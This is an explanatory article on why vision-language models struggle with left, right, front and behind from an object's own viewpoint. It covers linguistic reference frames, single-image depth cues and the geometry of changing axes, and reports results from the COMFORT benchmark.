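# Why vision-language models struggle with spatial relations seen from an object's own point of view

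## What "left of the car" can mean: reference frames in language and in vision-language models

A vision-language model (VLM) is a program that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, answer questions about them and guide robots. Many of those questions concern spatial relations, such as whether one thing is left of, right of, in front of or behind another. VLMs answer them much better when "left" means left from the camera's point of view than when it means left from the point of view of something in the picture. Linguists and psychologists studied this problem in humans long before VLMs existed, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

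A photograph shows a parked car facing the camera, with a ball beside it toward the left of the picture. At the left edge, a woman looks across the ball at the car. The sentence "the ball is to the right of the car" is false by the camera's axes but true by the car's own. The car faces the photographer, so its right is the photographer's left, and a driver sitting in it would have the ball on the right-hand side. The woman would probably say instead that the ball is in front of the car, because it lies between her and the car.

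In "the ball is left of the car", the car is the reference object and the ball is the target object. A reference frame is the origin and axes used to interpret words such as left, right, front and behind. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces COMFORT, a test of VLMs that uses computer-drawn scenes of this kind. In one example, the car is side-on, with its front toward the left of the picture, and the ball is on the far side of the car. The ball is behind the car from the camera's point of view, to the left of the car for a woman looking in from the side, and to the car's right from its own point of view.

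### Intrinsic, relative and absolute frames

The classification that most later work uses comes from Levinson (1996), in *Frames of Reference and Molyneux's Question*, who compared how languages describe positions on the horizontal plane. (Up and down cause less trouble, since gravity settles them for everyone.)

In an intrinsic frame, the axes belong to the reference object. A ball can be on a car's right wherever the viewer stands, because the car has its own right side. The relation has two terms, the target and the reference object. A relative frame adds the viewpoint as a third term. If one person sees the ball to the left of a tree, a person on the opposite side of the tree would say it is to the right. An absolute frame uses fixed bearings, such as north and south, which do not depend on a viewer or on which way the reference object points.

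Levinson distinguishes the frame from its origin. "From where the woman stands, the ball is in front of the car" is a relative description, like the photographer's, but from another person's viewpoint. "The ball is in front of the woman" is intrinsic, because the woman is both the reference object and the source of the axes.

Rotation distinguishes the frames. If the viewer walks round the scene, relative descriptions change and the others stay true. If the car turns on the spot, only the intrinsic description changes. If the car and ball turn together, as though on a turntable, only the intrinsic description stays true. An experimenter can therefore find out which frame a person or a model is using by turning the car and leaving the camera and ball in place.

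The frames also differ in the inferences they allow. From a fixed viewpoint, if A is left of B, then B is right of A, and the same goes for north and south. This inference can fail for intrinsic relations, since two cars parked side by side but facing opposite directions can each be on the other's right.

A car has an intrinsic left because it has a top and a front, which together determine its other sides. According to Levinson, English assigns fronts largely by function: the front of a television is the side people attend to, and the front of a car is the side that normally leads when it moves. A ball has no intrinsic front, so "left of the ball" has no intrinsic reading, and the speaker must take the axes from elsewhere. How an object's sides are assigned also depends on the language. Tzeltal, a Mayan language of southern Mexico, assigns them by the object's shape and mostly ignores its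 function.

Tzeltal is also Levinson's main example of an absolute system. Speakers in the district of Tenejapa use their words for "uphill" and "downhill" to mean roughly south and north, even on flat ground, and may ask for the uphill cup on a table. Their language has no way to say "pass the cup to the left". Levinson and colleagues asked Tenejapan and Dutch participants to memorise a row of toy animals, turn 180 degrees and rebuild the row on another table. On at least four out of five trials, 95% of the Dutch participants kept the row's direction relative to their own bodies, whereas 75% of the Tenejapans kept its compass direction.

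Levinson took this as evidence that the frame dominant in a language carries over into memory. Others doubt this. In *A framework for work on frames of reference*, Shusterman and Li describe an experiment by Li and Gleitman in which English speakers shifted toward the compass pattern when the experimenters raised the blinds in the testing room. On either account, judging directions relative to one's own body is a habit that people can drop. Work on VLMs mostly leaves out the absolute frame. Zhang and colleagues exclude it because it creates little ambiguity.

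### Lending a front to an object that has none

To say that a cat is "in front of the tree", a speaker has to assign the tree a front. Languages do this in at least three ways, all based on the viewer's own front, back, left and right.

English speakers usually reflect the axes. Levinson suggests picturing the axes on a sheet of acetate that is flipped over in front of the viewer and laid on the tree. The tree's front then points back at the viewer, while its left and right stay on the same sides as the viewer's. Levinson suspects that another analysis of English is more plausible, but reflection gets the directions in the correct order. Hausa, a West African language, translates the axes, sliding them forward onto the tree without turning them. The tree then faces the same way as the viewer, and a cat between the two is behind the tree. Tamil rotates the axes by 180 degrees, as if the tree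 were a person facing the viewer. Its front points at the viewer and its left and right change places, so a cat on the viewer's right is on the tree's left.

*How Relative is the Relative Frame of Reference?* (Beller and Bender, 2017) illustrates the difference with a ball that is closer to the observer than a box is, and to the observer's right. Under reflection, the ball is in front and to the right of the box. Under translation, it is behind and to the right, and under rotation, it is in front and to the left.

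Speakers of the same language do not all follow the same convention. In an earlier survey that Beller and Bender summarise, 89% of German speakers and 73% of English speakers preferred reflection, while speakers of Mandarin Chinese and Tongan preferred translation by 64% to 24%. In their own study, with reference objects that had no front, 49% of Japanese speakers preferred translation and 37% reflection. Rotation was rare in every language group, though about a tenth of the Farsi speakers favoured it.

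In test questions written in English, people disagree mostly about front and behind. Reflection and translation give the same left and right, so nearly all English speakers would answer a question about the camera's left the same way, but they may differ on "in front of." People are also less consistent when the reference object has a front of its own. Beller and Bender asked for the relation from the viewpoint of an observer drawn in the picture, yet some participants answered from the object's own axes. In the Norwegian and Farsi samples, participants kept to one frame on 75% of items when the reference object had a front, compared with 85% when it did not.

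### "Egocentric" and "allocentric"

Most papers on VLMs contrast egocentric relations with allocentric ones, rather than using Levinson's terms or the names of the projections. The word "allocentric" causes confusion because it has several uses. Shusterman and Li note that it can refer to viewpoints other than one's own (as in the port side of a ship), representations without any viewpoint (such as a bird's-eye view), cardinal directions, and sometimes another person's perspective.

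Much of psychology and neuroscience reserves "allocentric" for representations that don't depend on any observer. Filimon (2015), in *Are All Spatial Reference Frames Egocentric?*, defines an allocentric representation as one that locates an object relative to another external object, independently of where the self is or imagines itself to be. By that definition, someone who pictures the scene from the woman's position is still working egocentrically, because the axes are those of an imagined self. Even a relation between two fixed objects can depend on a viewer. In Filimon's example, a window is left of a door for someone outside the house and right of it for someone inside.

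VLM researchers usually use "allocentric" more broadly. *Perspective-Aware Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Mental Imagery Simulation* (2025) defines allocentric reasoning as answering questions from perspectives other than the camera's. *Allocentric Perceiver* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses both senses. It introduces the allocentric system as a world-centred "cognitive map" independent of the observer's position, then illustrates it with a bartender who asks a waiter for "the beer on my right". Which beer that is depends on where the bartender is standing and which way they are facing.

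Levinson's scheme does not match the division into egocentric and allocentric exactly either. Shusterman and Li point out that "the mug is left of the computer" has the same relative structure in Levinson's scheme whether the viewpoint is the speaker's or the listener's, while the egocentric/allocentric division separates the two cases. The terms in the last column below avoid this problem by naming each relation after whatever supplies its axes.

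| Question about the photograph | What supplies the axes | Levinson's frame | Usual label in VLM papers | Term used here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the camera, is the ball left of the car? | The camera | Relative | Egocentric | Camera-view relation |
| Is the ball on the car's own left? | The car | Intrinsic | Allocentric | Object-view relation |
| From the woman's position, is the ball left of the car? | The woman | Relative | Allocentric | Object-view relation |
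| If you stood behind the car and faced it, would the ball be left of it? | An observer who exists only in the question | Relative | Allocentric or hypothetical | Imagined viewpoint |

The same term covers the car's own left and the woman's view of the car because both require the position and facing direction (the way an object's own front points) of something visible in the scene. Levinson would separate the two.

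### Levels of perspective taking

Developmental psychologists study the same problem by asking when children understand that other people see things differently. Perspective taking is the ability to work out what is visible from another viewpoint, or how things look and are arranged from there. Surtees, Apperly and Samson (2013), in *The use of embodied self-rotation for visual and spatial perspective-taking*, describe the usual division into two levels. Level 1 concerns what someone can see. Children as young as three who are shown a cat on one side of a card can report that an adult facing the other side sees a dog. Level 2 concerns how something looks. When a picture of a turtle lies flat between a child of the same age and an adult, the child cannot yet report that a turtle that looks upright to the child looks upside down to the adult.

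Spatial judgments divide in a similar way. Surtees and colleagues found that adults can judge whether something is in front of or behind another person equally easily from any angle, but find it harder to judge that person's left and right as the angle between their positions grows. This is probably because people can judge front and behind by tracing a line of sight, but have to mentally rotate themselves into the other position to judge left and right. *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (Prunty, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this division to AI models, with front and behind at level 1 and left and right at level 2. A test score that pools all four directions therefore mixes judgments that people make in different ways.

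An object doesn't need a mind to have a spatial perspective. Surtees and colleagues observe that a book can be to the front and left of a chair, just as it can be to the front and left of a person. A person who closes both eyes loses their visual perspective but keeps their spatial one. For these reasons, Surtees and colleagues tie spatial perspective taking to the intrinsic frame. For the same reasons, it makes sense to ask what is to a car's own left, even though a car can't see.

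### From image to answer in a VLM

Most VLMs share a basic design. They first cut the image into small square patches. For example, an image of 336 by 336 pixels, cut into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, gives a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches. A vision encoder, a neural network trained on large numbers of images, turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers) and mixes information between the vectors, so that each also holds some information about the patch's surroundings. A position code gives the network each patch's location in the image. A small connecting network then converts the results into visual tokens, which are vectors in the same format as those for pieces of words. The language model takes the visual tokens and the question as input and produces its answer one token at a time.

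The position code gives each patch's location in the flat picture. It places the ball's patches to the left of the car's, which is most of the information needed to answer a question about the camera's left. An ordinary photograph doesn't directly record how far away the ball is or which way the car points, so the network has to infer both from appearance.

### Four candidate explanations

A model might fail on object-view relations because it defaults to the camera's view, whichever frame the question names. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue this in *AlloEgo-VLM*, using a picture of a sofa that faces the observer. Asked to find the plant to the right of the sofa, a typical VLM takes "right" as the observer's right and picks the wrong plant. They blame training data that rarely label reference frames or which way objects face. Wang and colleagues point out that the captions "the bag is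 to the left of the man" and "the bag is to the right of the man" can both be true of one photograph, and that training text seldom records which frame the writer had in mind.

The sofa example is weaker than it looks because the request doesn't specify a reference frame. Zhang and colleagues note that English speakers tend to mean the viewer's frame when they don't specify one, so the typical VLM is following an ordinary convention. Using the viewer's frame becomes an error once the question specifies another viewpoint. *Perspective-Aware Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Mental Imagery Simulation* reports that VLMs often revert to the camera's view even then.

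Models may also fail because they judge depth poorly. Depth order, meaning which of two objects is nearer to the camera, matters most when the reference object is side-on to the camera. If the car's front points to the left of the picture, its right is the far side, so the ball is on the car's right if it is farther away than the car and on its left if it is nearer. A model that misjudges depth would fail here even if it understood the question.

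The trouble may instead lie in working out which way the object faces. When Chen and colleagues built their training set, they had GPT-4o draft descriptions of images and then corrected the drafts. They found the object-view direction especially error-prone because it depends so heavily on which way the reference object faces, and people had to fix those entries by hand. Prunty and colleagues test the reading of facing direction separately. They show a figure in a room from above and ask for the colour of the wall in front of it, which requires knowing which way the figure faces but no judgment of left or right.

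Finally, a model may have all the information it needs and fail to combine it. It could represent where the ball is, how far away it is and which way the car points, and still not work out which side of the car the ball is on. *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2026) raises a version of this idea and uses control questions to separate knowing that another observer's view differs from performing the rotation that produces that view. Wang and colleagues divide the work in a similar way. Their system estimates the objects' positions in space, then the reference object's facing direction, and then converts the positions into that object's axes.

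A single wrong answer rarely shows which of these explanations is correct. Suppose a VLM wrongly places the ball on the car's own left in the photograph of the car facing the camera. The model may have defaulted to the camera's view or mistaken the car's front for its rear. It may also have failed to combine the steps and fallen back on the layout of the picture. Depth matters little here because the ball and car are side by side. If the car is instead side-on and the ball is directly behind it from the camera's viewpoint, the camera's frame gives neither "left" nor "right", so a model that chooses the wrong one cannot simply have copied the camera's view.

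## What one image leaves open, and how a camera view is turned into an object's view

To tell whether a ball is on a car's own left, a viewer has to infer from a flat picture how far away the ball and the car are and which way the car faces. The viewer then has to work out the ball's position along the car's axes instead of the camera's.

### One ray, one pixel

The simplest model of a camera is a pinhole. Light passes in straight lines through a single point and forms an image on a flat surface. Let X be a point's distance to the camera's right, Y its distance below the camera, and Z its depth, meaning its distance straight ahead. The point appears in the image at

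u = f X / Z and v = f Y / Z

where u is the number of pixels to the right of the image's centre and v the number below it. The focal length f, also in pixels, sets the magnification.

Dividing by Z makes distant things look small, but it also loses the depth. If X, Y and Z all double, u and v stay the same. So every point on a ray (a straight line running out from the camera) lands on the same pixel.

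Suppose the focal length f is 1,000 pixels and the camera is 1.5 m above a level floor. A ball 30 cm across, resting on the floor 6 m away, is about 50 pixels wide in the picture, and so is a 20 cm ball 4 m away. If the smaller ball hangs from a thin thread half a metre above the floor, on the line from the camera to the larger one, it fills exactly the same pixels.

Whole scenes have the same problem. The textbook chapter *Single-view Geometry* shows a photograph that could depict a man in a field, a painting lying on the ground or a collection of floating objects. Infinitely many other arrangements would produce the same photograph from the same camera position, though very few of them are plausible.

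The focal length adds another ambiguity. *Adapting Monocular Depth Estimation in Novel Scenes through Disparity Refinement* (2026) points out that multiplying the focal length and every depth by the same number while keeping X and Y fixed does not change the image. A zoomed-in photograph of a deep scene can match a wide-angle photograph of a shallow one.

Not everything that a single image leaves open matters for spatial language. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes metric depth, which is in real units such as metres, from relative depth, which is correct only up to an unknown scale and sometimes an added constant. Doubling every distance and size in a scene doesn't move anything from a car's left to its right. A model can therefore answer most questions about left, right, front and behind without estimating any distance in metres,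 as long as it gets the proportions right.

### Clues to depth and direction

People infer depth in photographs from pictorial cues. Sinauer's *Sensation & Perception, 4e* covers seven, including occlusion (one object hiding part of another), the known size of familiar things, height in the picture, converging perspective lines and the loss of contrast in distant scenery. No cue is always available or always reliable, so people combine them.

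Familiar size is a depth cue because the projection equation can be solved for depth. An object of true height H that is s pixels tall in the image is at depth Z = f H / s. If f is 1,000 pixels, a car that is 1.5 m tall and takes up 300 pixels is 5 m away. According to *Learning to Estimate Depth from a Single Image*, known sizes can give absolute depth, whereas many other cues give only relative depth. Apparent size influences people's distance judgments even when they don't know an object's true size. In an experiment described in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (van Dijk and de Croon, 2019), it affected how far away people judged cubes to be, although the cubes varied in size and other cues were present.

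Occlusion gives depth order but not distance. If a full-sized car hides part of a ball, the ball is behind the car from the camera's viewpoint. Depth order is often enough to answer the question, but occlusion doesn't help when the objects don't overlap in the picture.

Perspective lines show direction as well as depth. Parallel edges in a scene appear to converge on a vanishing point, whose position depends on the edges' direction. If the long edges of a car run at 45 degrees to the camera's line of sight, they converge 1,000 pixels to one side of the centre when the focal length f is 1,000 pixels. The edges show the line the car lies along but not which end is the front. To tell which, a viewer has to recognise something like the headlights or the windscreen. A boxy van seen from directly in front has nearly the same outline as one seen from directly behind, and confusing the two reverses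 the van's left and right.

All these cues depend on assumptions about the world, such as that the car is a normal size or that the edges of a building are parallel. Liu and colleagues describe how early programs applied hand-written rules about shading, perspective and other cues, while newer ones learn the regularities from large collections of images. What a network learns depends on the collection. Early networks trained on indoor scenes failed on road scenes, and vice versa.

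People also make strong assumptions about perspective. *Estimation of the Horizon in Photographed Outdoor Scenes by Human and Machine* describes experiments in which participants judged the heights of objects in simple line drawings and assumed a particular perspective even when the drawing contained no hint of a horizon.

### Height in the picture

The ground-plane cue uses an object's height in the picture to judge its distance. Take a level camera at height h above a flat floor. Every point on the floor is h below the camera, so Y = h, and the second projection equation becomes

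v = f h / Z

For a level camera, the horizon passes through the centre of the image, so v is the point's distance below the horizon. With f = 1,000 pixels and h = 1.5 m, a point on the floor appears 300 pixels below the horizon at 5 m, 150 pixels at 10 m and 75 pixels at 20 m. Farther points on the floor are higher in the picture, and they crowd together near the horizon. A one-pixel error in v therefore changes the estimated distance by about 7 cm at 10 m and about 60 cm at 30 m.

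Comparing the depths of two objects takes less information than measuring either depth. The ratio of their depths is the inverse of the ratio of how far their bases are below the horizon in the image, whatever the camera's focal length and height. Ordering them by depth doesn't require knowing where the horizon is, because the farther object's base is higher in the image.

The horizon also helps in judging how tall objects on the floor are, because it marks the camera's height at any distance. In this example, a post that reaches the horizon is 1.5 m tall, and one that reaches halfway from its base to the horizon is 75 cm tall.

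People use a version of this cue when they look at real floors, dividing their eye height by the tangent of the angle at which they look down. Leyrer, Linkenauger and colleagues (2015), in *The Importance of Postural Cues for Determining Eye Height*, tested where the eye height comes from. Fifty-four participants stood in a virtual environment and judged distances of 4, 5 and 6 m. Their average estimate was 4.04 m when the virtual viewpoint matched their real eye height, 5.23 m when the experimenters secretly lowered it by 50 cm, and 3.17 m when they raised it by the same amount. These shifts are consistent with participants still using the eye height they felt from their posture. Someone looking at a photograph can't feel how high the photographer held the camera, so the absolute distance is harder to judge than the order.

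The cue fails when objects don't rest on the same level floor. A cup on a shelf 1 m high and 5 m away appears 100 pixels below the horizon, just as a cup on the floor 15 m away does. The hanging ball in the earlier example causes the same mistake.

For objects above the camera, the rule reverses, and farther objects appear lower in the picture. Lamps on a ceiling 2.5 m high appear 200 pixels above the horizon at 5 m and 100 pixels above it at 10 m. Van Dijk and de Croon cite work by Epstein showing that people adjust for this and see lower objects as farther away when the background looks like a ceiling.

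The errors caused by tilting the camera depend on the direction of the tilt. Pointing it one degree downward moves the horizon up by about 17 pixels. A viewer who assumes the horizon is still in the centre would place an object 10 m away at about 11.3 m, but would still order objects correctly by depth. Rolling the camera sideways can change the order. Suppose two objects on the floor are both 10 m away, one 2 m left of the camera's line of sight and the other 2 m right of it. After a roll of 10 degrees, a viewer who ignores the roll would place one at about 8 m and the other at about 13 m.

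In ordinary pictures the rule works most of the time. In *Why Far Looks Up*, Min, Jung and colleagues (2026) sorted the depth questions in EmbSpatial-Bench, a benchmark of indoor scenes, by whether the farther object was higher in the picture. It was higher in 80.9% of them, lower in 10.7%, and at nearly the same height in the rest. These figures don't measure the ground-plane cue exactly, because Min and colleagues compared the centres of the objects rather than the points where they touch the floor. If the camera is 1.5 m up, for example, the centre of a 3 m tree appears at the same height in the picture however far away the tree is. Still, a model that always picked the higher object as the farther one would do well on such a benchmark, and Min and colleagues found that VLMs do rely on height in this way.

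### From the camera's axes to the car's

Once a viewer has estimated the depths, the projection equations give the positions. Rearranging the first equation gives X = u Z / f, so an object's sideways position in metres depends on its depth.

The remaining steps are to subtract the reference object's position from the target's and then rotate the resulting offset so that the axes follow the reference object's facing direction. Wang and colleagues write this as Rᵀ(P − O), where P is the target's position, O is the reference object's position and R contains the reference object's axes. Their system (described further in the section on repairs) then answers "is the bag behind the man?" by checking whether the bag's forward coordinate is negative.

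On level ground, a view from above is enough. Let x run to the camera's right and z run away from the camera. The target's offset is (dx, dz), and the reference object's front points along (a, b), an arrow of length 1. Then

forward = a dx + b dz

rightward = b dx − a dz

A positive forward value means the target is in front of the reference object, and a positive rightward value means it is to the object's own right. When the object faces the same way as the camera, its arrow is (0, 1), and the formulas give the same values as the camera's axes.

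Suppose the car faces the camera and the target is 1 m from the car, toward the camera's right. The car's arrow is (0, −1) and the offset is (1, 0). The forward value is 0 and the rightward value is −1, so the target is directly to the car's left, even though it is on the camera's right. Depth doesn't affect the result here because the car and the target are equally far from the camera.

If the car instead faces the camera's right and the target is at offset (0.2, 1), the arrow is (1, 0). The forward value is then 0.2 and the rightward value is −1, so the target is on the car's left, slightly ahead of its centre. It is on the left only because it is farther from the camera than the car is. If a viewer gets the depth order wrong and places the target at (0.2, −1), the rightward value becomes +1 and the answer changes to "right".

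The two balls from the start of this section show that an image may not reveal which side of an object something is on. Suppose a toy car is on the floor 5 m in front of the camera, facing the camera's right. The 30 cm ball, resting on the floor 6 m away and 20 cm to the right, is on the car's left. The 20 cm ball, hanging 4 m away, would fill the same pixels but be on the car's right. A shadow on the floor or a visible thread would distinguish the scenes. Without them, a viewer has to rely on the fact that balls usually lie on floors.

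If the car is at an angle, even the correct depth order may not be enough. For example, the car might face halfway between the camera's right and the camera itself, with a ball 1 m to the right of the car as the camera sees it. The ball is on the car's left if it is 0.5 m nearer to the camera than the car is, but on the car's right if it is 1.5 m nearer. The depth order is the same in both cases, so the viewer has to compare the difference in depth with the sideways distance.

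The answer is less sensitive to errors in facing direction. In the side-on example, the ball lies 79 degrees from the car's front, so a viewer can misjudge the facing direction by many degrees and still answer correctly. But mistaking the front for the rear always swaps left with right and front with behind.

A single image can leave depth and focal length ambiguous, so a viewer who assumes the wrong focal length may stretch the whole scene in depth, including the car. This doesn't move any object from the car's left to its right, but it can move one from in front of the car to behind it. Suppose the car faces away from the camera and to the right at 45 degrees, and a ball is 2 m to the right of the car from the camera's viewpoint and 1 m nearer to the camera. The ball is slightly in front of the car, but doubling all the depths puts it slightly behind. The stretched car would no longer have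 square corners, so a viewer who knows what cars look like could notice the mistake.

### What each kind of question needs

The table shows what a viewer must know to answer each question about a ball and a car. "Order" means which object is nearer to the camera, and "amount" means both that and how the difference in depth compares with the sideways distance.

| Question | Position in the image | Depth | Facing direction |
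|---|---|---|---|
| Is the ball left or right of the car from the camera? | Yes | No | No |
| Is the ball nearer to the camera than the car? | No | Order | No |
| Is it on the car's own left or right, if the car faces the camera or directly away? | Yes | Usually no | Yes |
| Is it on the car's own left or right, if the car is side-on? | No | Order | Yes |
| Is it on the car's own left or right, if the car is at an angle? | Yes | Amount | Yes |
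| Is it on the left or right of someone standing at the car and facing the door? | Yes | Amount | From the positions of the car and door |

The third row includes "usually" because the rule can fail when objects are at very different depths. Suppose a car is 10 m away and 2 m to the camera's right, and a ball is 4 m away and 1 m to the right. If f is 1,000 pixels, the ball appears 50 pixels to the right of the car in the picture, but in space it is 1 m to the car's left as seen from the camera. If the car faces the camera, the ball is on the car's own right, so reversing the left-right order in the picture gives the wrong answer.

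For the imagined viewpoint in the last row, the facing direction comes from the question itself. Wang and colleagues calculate it by drawing an arrow from the observer's position to the thing the observer faces. A model that is poor at recognising the fronts of objects could still answer this kind of question if it can estimate positions.

A test that pools object-view questions therefore mixes items with different requirements. If a model fails when the car is side-on but succeeds when it faces the camera, depth is a likely cause. If the model fails when the car faces the camera but succeeds when it faces directly away, depth cannot be the main problem. A car facing away has the same left and right as the camera, so a model that defaults to the camera's view would answer those items correctly without working out the car's view.

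### How small errors add up

A model has more chances to go wrong on a question that takes more steps. Suppose an object-view question requires locating the objects in the image, judging their depths, reading the facing direction and converting the offset. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all four right about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). It would score 90% on a question about the camera's left that needs only the first step. The gap would be about 24 percentage points, even though the model is equally good at every step.

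The gap would be a little smaller on a test with only two possible answers, because two errors can cancel out. A model that gets both the depth order and the facing direction of a side-on car backwards will still answer correctly. If every error reverses the answer, the expected score after four steps is about 70%.

However, the errors are probably not independent. An object that is small, distant or half hidden makes several steps hard at once. In *LeRF*, Xiao, Jia and colleagues (2026) train VLMs to draw a reference object's axes on the picture, and they describe three kinds of failure. The model may choose the wrong reference object, draw the axes in the wrong directions, or reason badly from axes that are roughly correct. Choosing the wrong object also causes errors in the later steps, because the model then reads that object's facing direction instead of the correct one's.

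The same four steps, each right 90% of the time, could all be right on anywhere from 60% to 90% of the pictures. The result is 60% if no two errors fall on the same picture, and 90% if all the errors fall on the same tenth of the pictures. Measuring each step separately is therefore not enough to predict the final score, and an experimenter has to measure the steps on the same pictures.

Some errors are also systematic. Min and colleagues found that VLMs judge depth less accurately when the farther object is lower in the picture. A model could judge depth correctly in 90% of ordinary photographs and still be wrong about most objects on high shelves.

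Accumulated random errors and systematic bias affect scores differently. On a balanced test with two possible answers, independent errors can lower the score toward 50%, but not below it as long as each step is right more often than wrong. A model that always answers from the camera's view would score zero on left and right when the car faces the camera. A model that always mixed up front and rear would also score zero there, but it would fail on cars facing away too, while the model using the camera's view would get those right.

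### Is missing information the explanation?

Spatial relations from an object's point of view depend on depth and the object's facing direction, and one image determines neither without further assumptions. This ambiguity may not be why VLMs fail on them.

But people answer such questions from the same single pictures, and usually get them right. Someone standing in a real room also gets information from using two eyes, moving around and feeling their own posture. A photograph removes most of that. As Sinauer notes, the specks of light in an image on a monitor are all at the same distance from the viewer. People interpret the photograph using what they know about how large cars are, which end is the front and where balls tend to rest. Networks that estimate depth from single images show that computer programs can learn at least some of this. If a VLM fails on a question that people can answer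 from the same picture, the fault is in what the model has learned or how it uses that knowledge.

Missing depth alone also doesn't explain which kinds of question are hardest. Judging which of two objects is nearer to the camera is a camera-view question, yet it requires depth. Judging whether a ball is to a car's own left or right when the car faces the camera usually requires no depth, because the visible headlights show which way the car is facing. If missing depth were the whole explanation, models should find the first question harder than the second.

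Some items have no determinate answer. A round table or a ball has no left of its own, so the question has to supply a direction. If walls hide both ends of a car, you can tell from its edges how it is aligned but not which way it faces. Xiao and colleagues excluded object categories without well-defined directions from their training data, and they warn that the predicted axes are unreliable when an object is heavily occluded or its appearance is ambiguous.

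Some cases are also borderline. Xiao and colleagues assigned directions by hand to each category in one of their datasets, and the categories they kept include mugs, spoons and shrimps. A sensible person might disagree with any choice of front for a spoon.

Questions with no determinate answer limit the score anyone can expect. If they make up 10% of a two-answer test, even a perfect reasoner would average 95%, because it could only guess on them. People face the same limit, so comparing models with people on the same questions accounts for it. Where people disagree about a picture, a model's "wrong" answer is weak evidence of poor spatial reasoning.

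## Controlled scenes in which only the reference frame changes

In COMFORT, Zhang and colleagues pair each picture with several questions that differ only in the viewpoint they name. If a model does worse on the object-view questions, harder pictures can't be the reason. They tested nine VLMs from 2023 and 2024. Those models are now out of date, but later studies still build on the design.

### The scenes and the questions

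Zhang and colleagues made the pictures in Blender, a 3D graphics program. In the larger of their two sets, COMFORT-CAR, the target is a basketball. The reference object is one of ten things with a clear front: a horse, car, bench, laptop, rubber duck, chair, dog, sofa, bed or bicycle. The scene also includes a woman whom the speaker might be addressing. She always faces the right of the picture, while the reference object faces either left or right.

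The ball circles the reference object in steps of 10 degrees, giving 36 pictures. For each picture, the model must say whether the ball is to the left of, to the right of, in front of or behind the reference object. Each question comes in four wordings. The simplest is "Is the basketball to the left of the car?" The others begin "From the camera's viewpoint", "From the woman's viewpoint" or "From the car's viewpoint". With ten objects, two facing directions and five variants of each scene (in colour or camera position, for example), this makes 57,600 questions.

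The smaller set, COMFORT-BALL, uses a second ball as the reference object. A ball has no front, so the set tests how models assign one to it. All 720 questions specify the camera's viewpoint.

### Scoring the answers

For each question, Zhang and colleagues divide the model's probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". They count any result above 0.5 as a "yes".

For the accuracy score, each relation counts as true over half the circle. A ball 60 degrees from straight left counts as left, but a ball 100 degrees from it does not. The two positions at exactly 90 degrees are excluded from that half, so "yes" is correct for 17 of the 36 pictures. A model that always answers "yes" therefore scores 47.2%, and one that always answers "no" scores 52.8%.

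Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that half a circle is a wide region to count as "left." A speaker who said "left" only when the ball was within 45 degrees of straight left would score 78%. But that speaker would score the same from every viewpoint, so the choice of region can't explain a difference in scores between viewpoints.

A bigger problem is that language models tend to say "yes". To allow for this, the second measure looks at how the probability changes as the ball moves. Zhang and colleagues rescale each model's probabilities so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, then compare them with the curve

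(cos θ + 1) / 2

where θ is the angle between the ball and the ideal direction. For "left", the curve is at 1 when the ball is straight to the left, 0.75 at 60 degrees, 0.5 at 90 degrees and 0 on the opposite side. A model with a rescaled probability of 0.55 at 60 degrees is off by 0.2 there. The cosine error is the root mean square of these differences, multiplied by 100. A perfect match scores 0, and random answers scored 46.3.

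The two measures can give very different results. GLaMM, a model trained to link phrases to regions of a picture, scored 47.2% when the question named the camera's viewpoint, the same as it would get by always saying "yes". Yet its cosine error was 23.3, better than GPT-4o's 28.1. GLaMM gave "yes" a higher probability as the ball approached the right place, but it hardly ever answered "no".

Two further measures test whether a model's answers agree with each other. Symmetry consistency compares mirror-image positions. If the ball is 30 degrees to one side of the car's front, "in front" should be as likely as when it is 30 degrees to the other side, so probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 give a discrepancy of 0.3. Opposite consistency compares opposite words for the same picture. If "left" gets a probability of 0.8, "right" should get 0.2, so a model that gives 0.8 to both is off by 0.6. A model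 that always swapped left and right would pass both tests, because neither measures correctness.

### Results in English

When the question named no viewpoint, the answers of six of the nine models matched the camera's frame best. GPT-4o's cosine error was 35.1 against the camera's frame, 50.9 against the reference object's and 51.3 against the woman's. The other three models, all from the BLIP family, did not clearly match any frame. They also made many mistakes about which objects were in the pictures, so their failure may have little to do with spatial reasoning.

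In COMFORT-BALL, the same six models followed the English convention of reflection, in which the near side of the ball is its front. GPT-4o's answers were 89.2% correct by that convention, compared with 57.8% by translation and 47.5% by rotation.

The next table gives the COMFORT-CAR results when the question named a viewpoint.

| Model | Accuracy, camera's view | Accuracy, object's view | Accuracy, woman's view | Cosine error, camera's view | Cosine error, object's view |
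|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 85.6% | 51.0% | 53.2% | 18.8 | 51.0 |
| GPT-4o | 78.3% | 53.4% | 49.1% | 28.1 | 44.6 |
| MiniCPM-V | 72.4% | 49.9% | 52.9% | 24.6 | 47.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 55.2% | 48.3% | 48.2% | 18.4 | 45.7 |
| mBLIP-BLOOMZ | 51.9% | 49.8% | 49.6% | 55.4 | 54.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 51.6% | 47.3% | 47.5% | 23.9 | 45.0 |
| GLaMM | 47.2% | 47.2% | 47.2% | 23.3 | 44.2 |
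| InstructBLIP-7B | 47.2% | 47.2% | 47.2% | 43.5 | 42.3 |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 47.2% | 47.2% | 47.2% | 43.8 | 43.2 |

No model did much better than chance when asked to answer from the object's or the woman's viewpoint. GPT-4o's answers matched the object's frame 55.2% of the time when the question named no viewpoint, and naming the object's viewpoint did not raise that rate.

Even from the camera's viewpoint, models handled left and right better than front and back. GPT-4o scored 91.7% on "left" and 93.9% on "right", but 58.6% on "in front of" and 69.0% on "behind". Poor depth perception could cause this gap.

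GPT-4o scored 80.0% on "in front of" and 87.8% on "behind" in the ball scenes, where the questions also depend on depth order, which suggests that something other than depth order is causing the trouble. Unlike a ball, a horse or a sofa has its own front, which in these pictures points at right angles to the camera's line of sight. GPT-4o may have been mixing the object's frame with the camera's. When the question named no viewpoint, its answers about "behind" fitted the object's frame about as well as the camera's, with errors of 36.7 and 38.3. The comparison with the ball scenes is imperfect because they also lack the woman.

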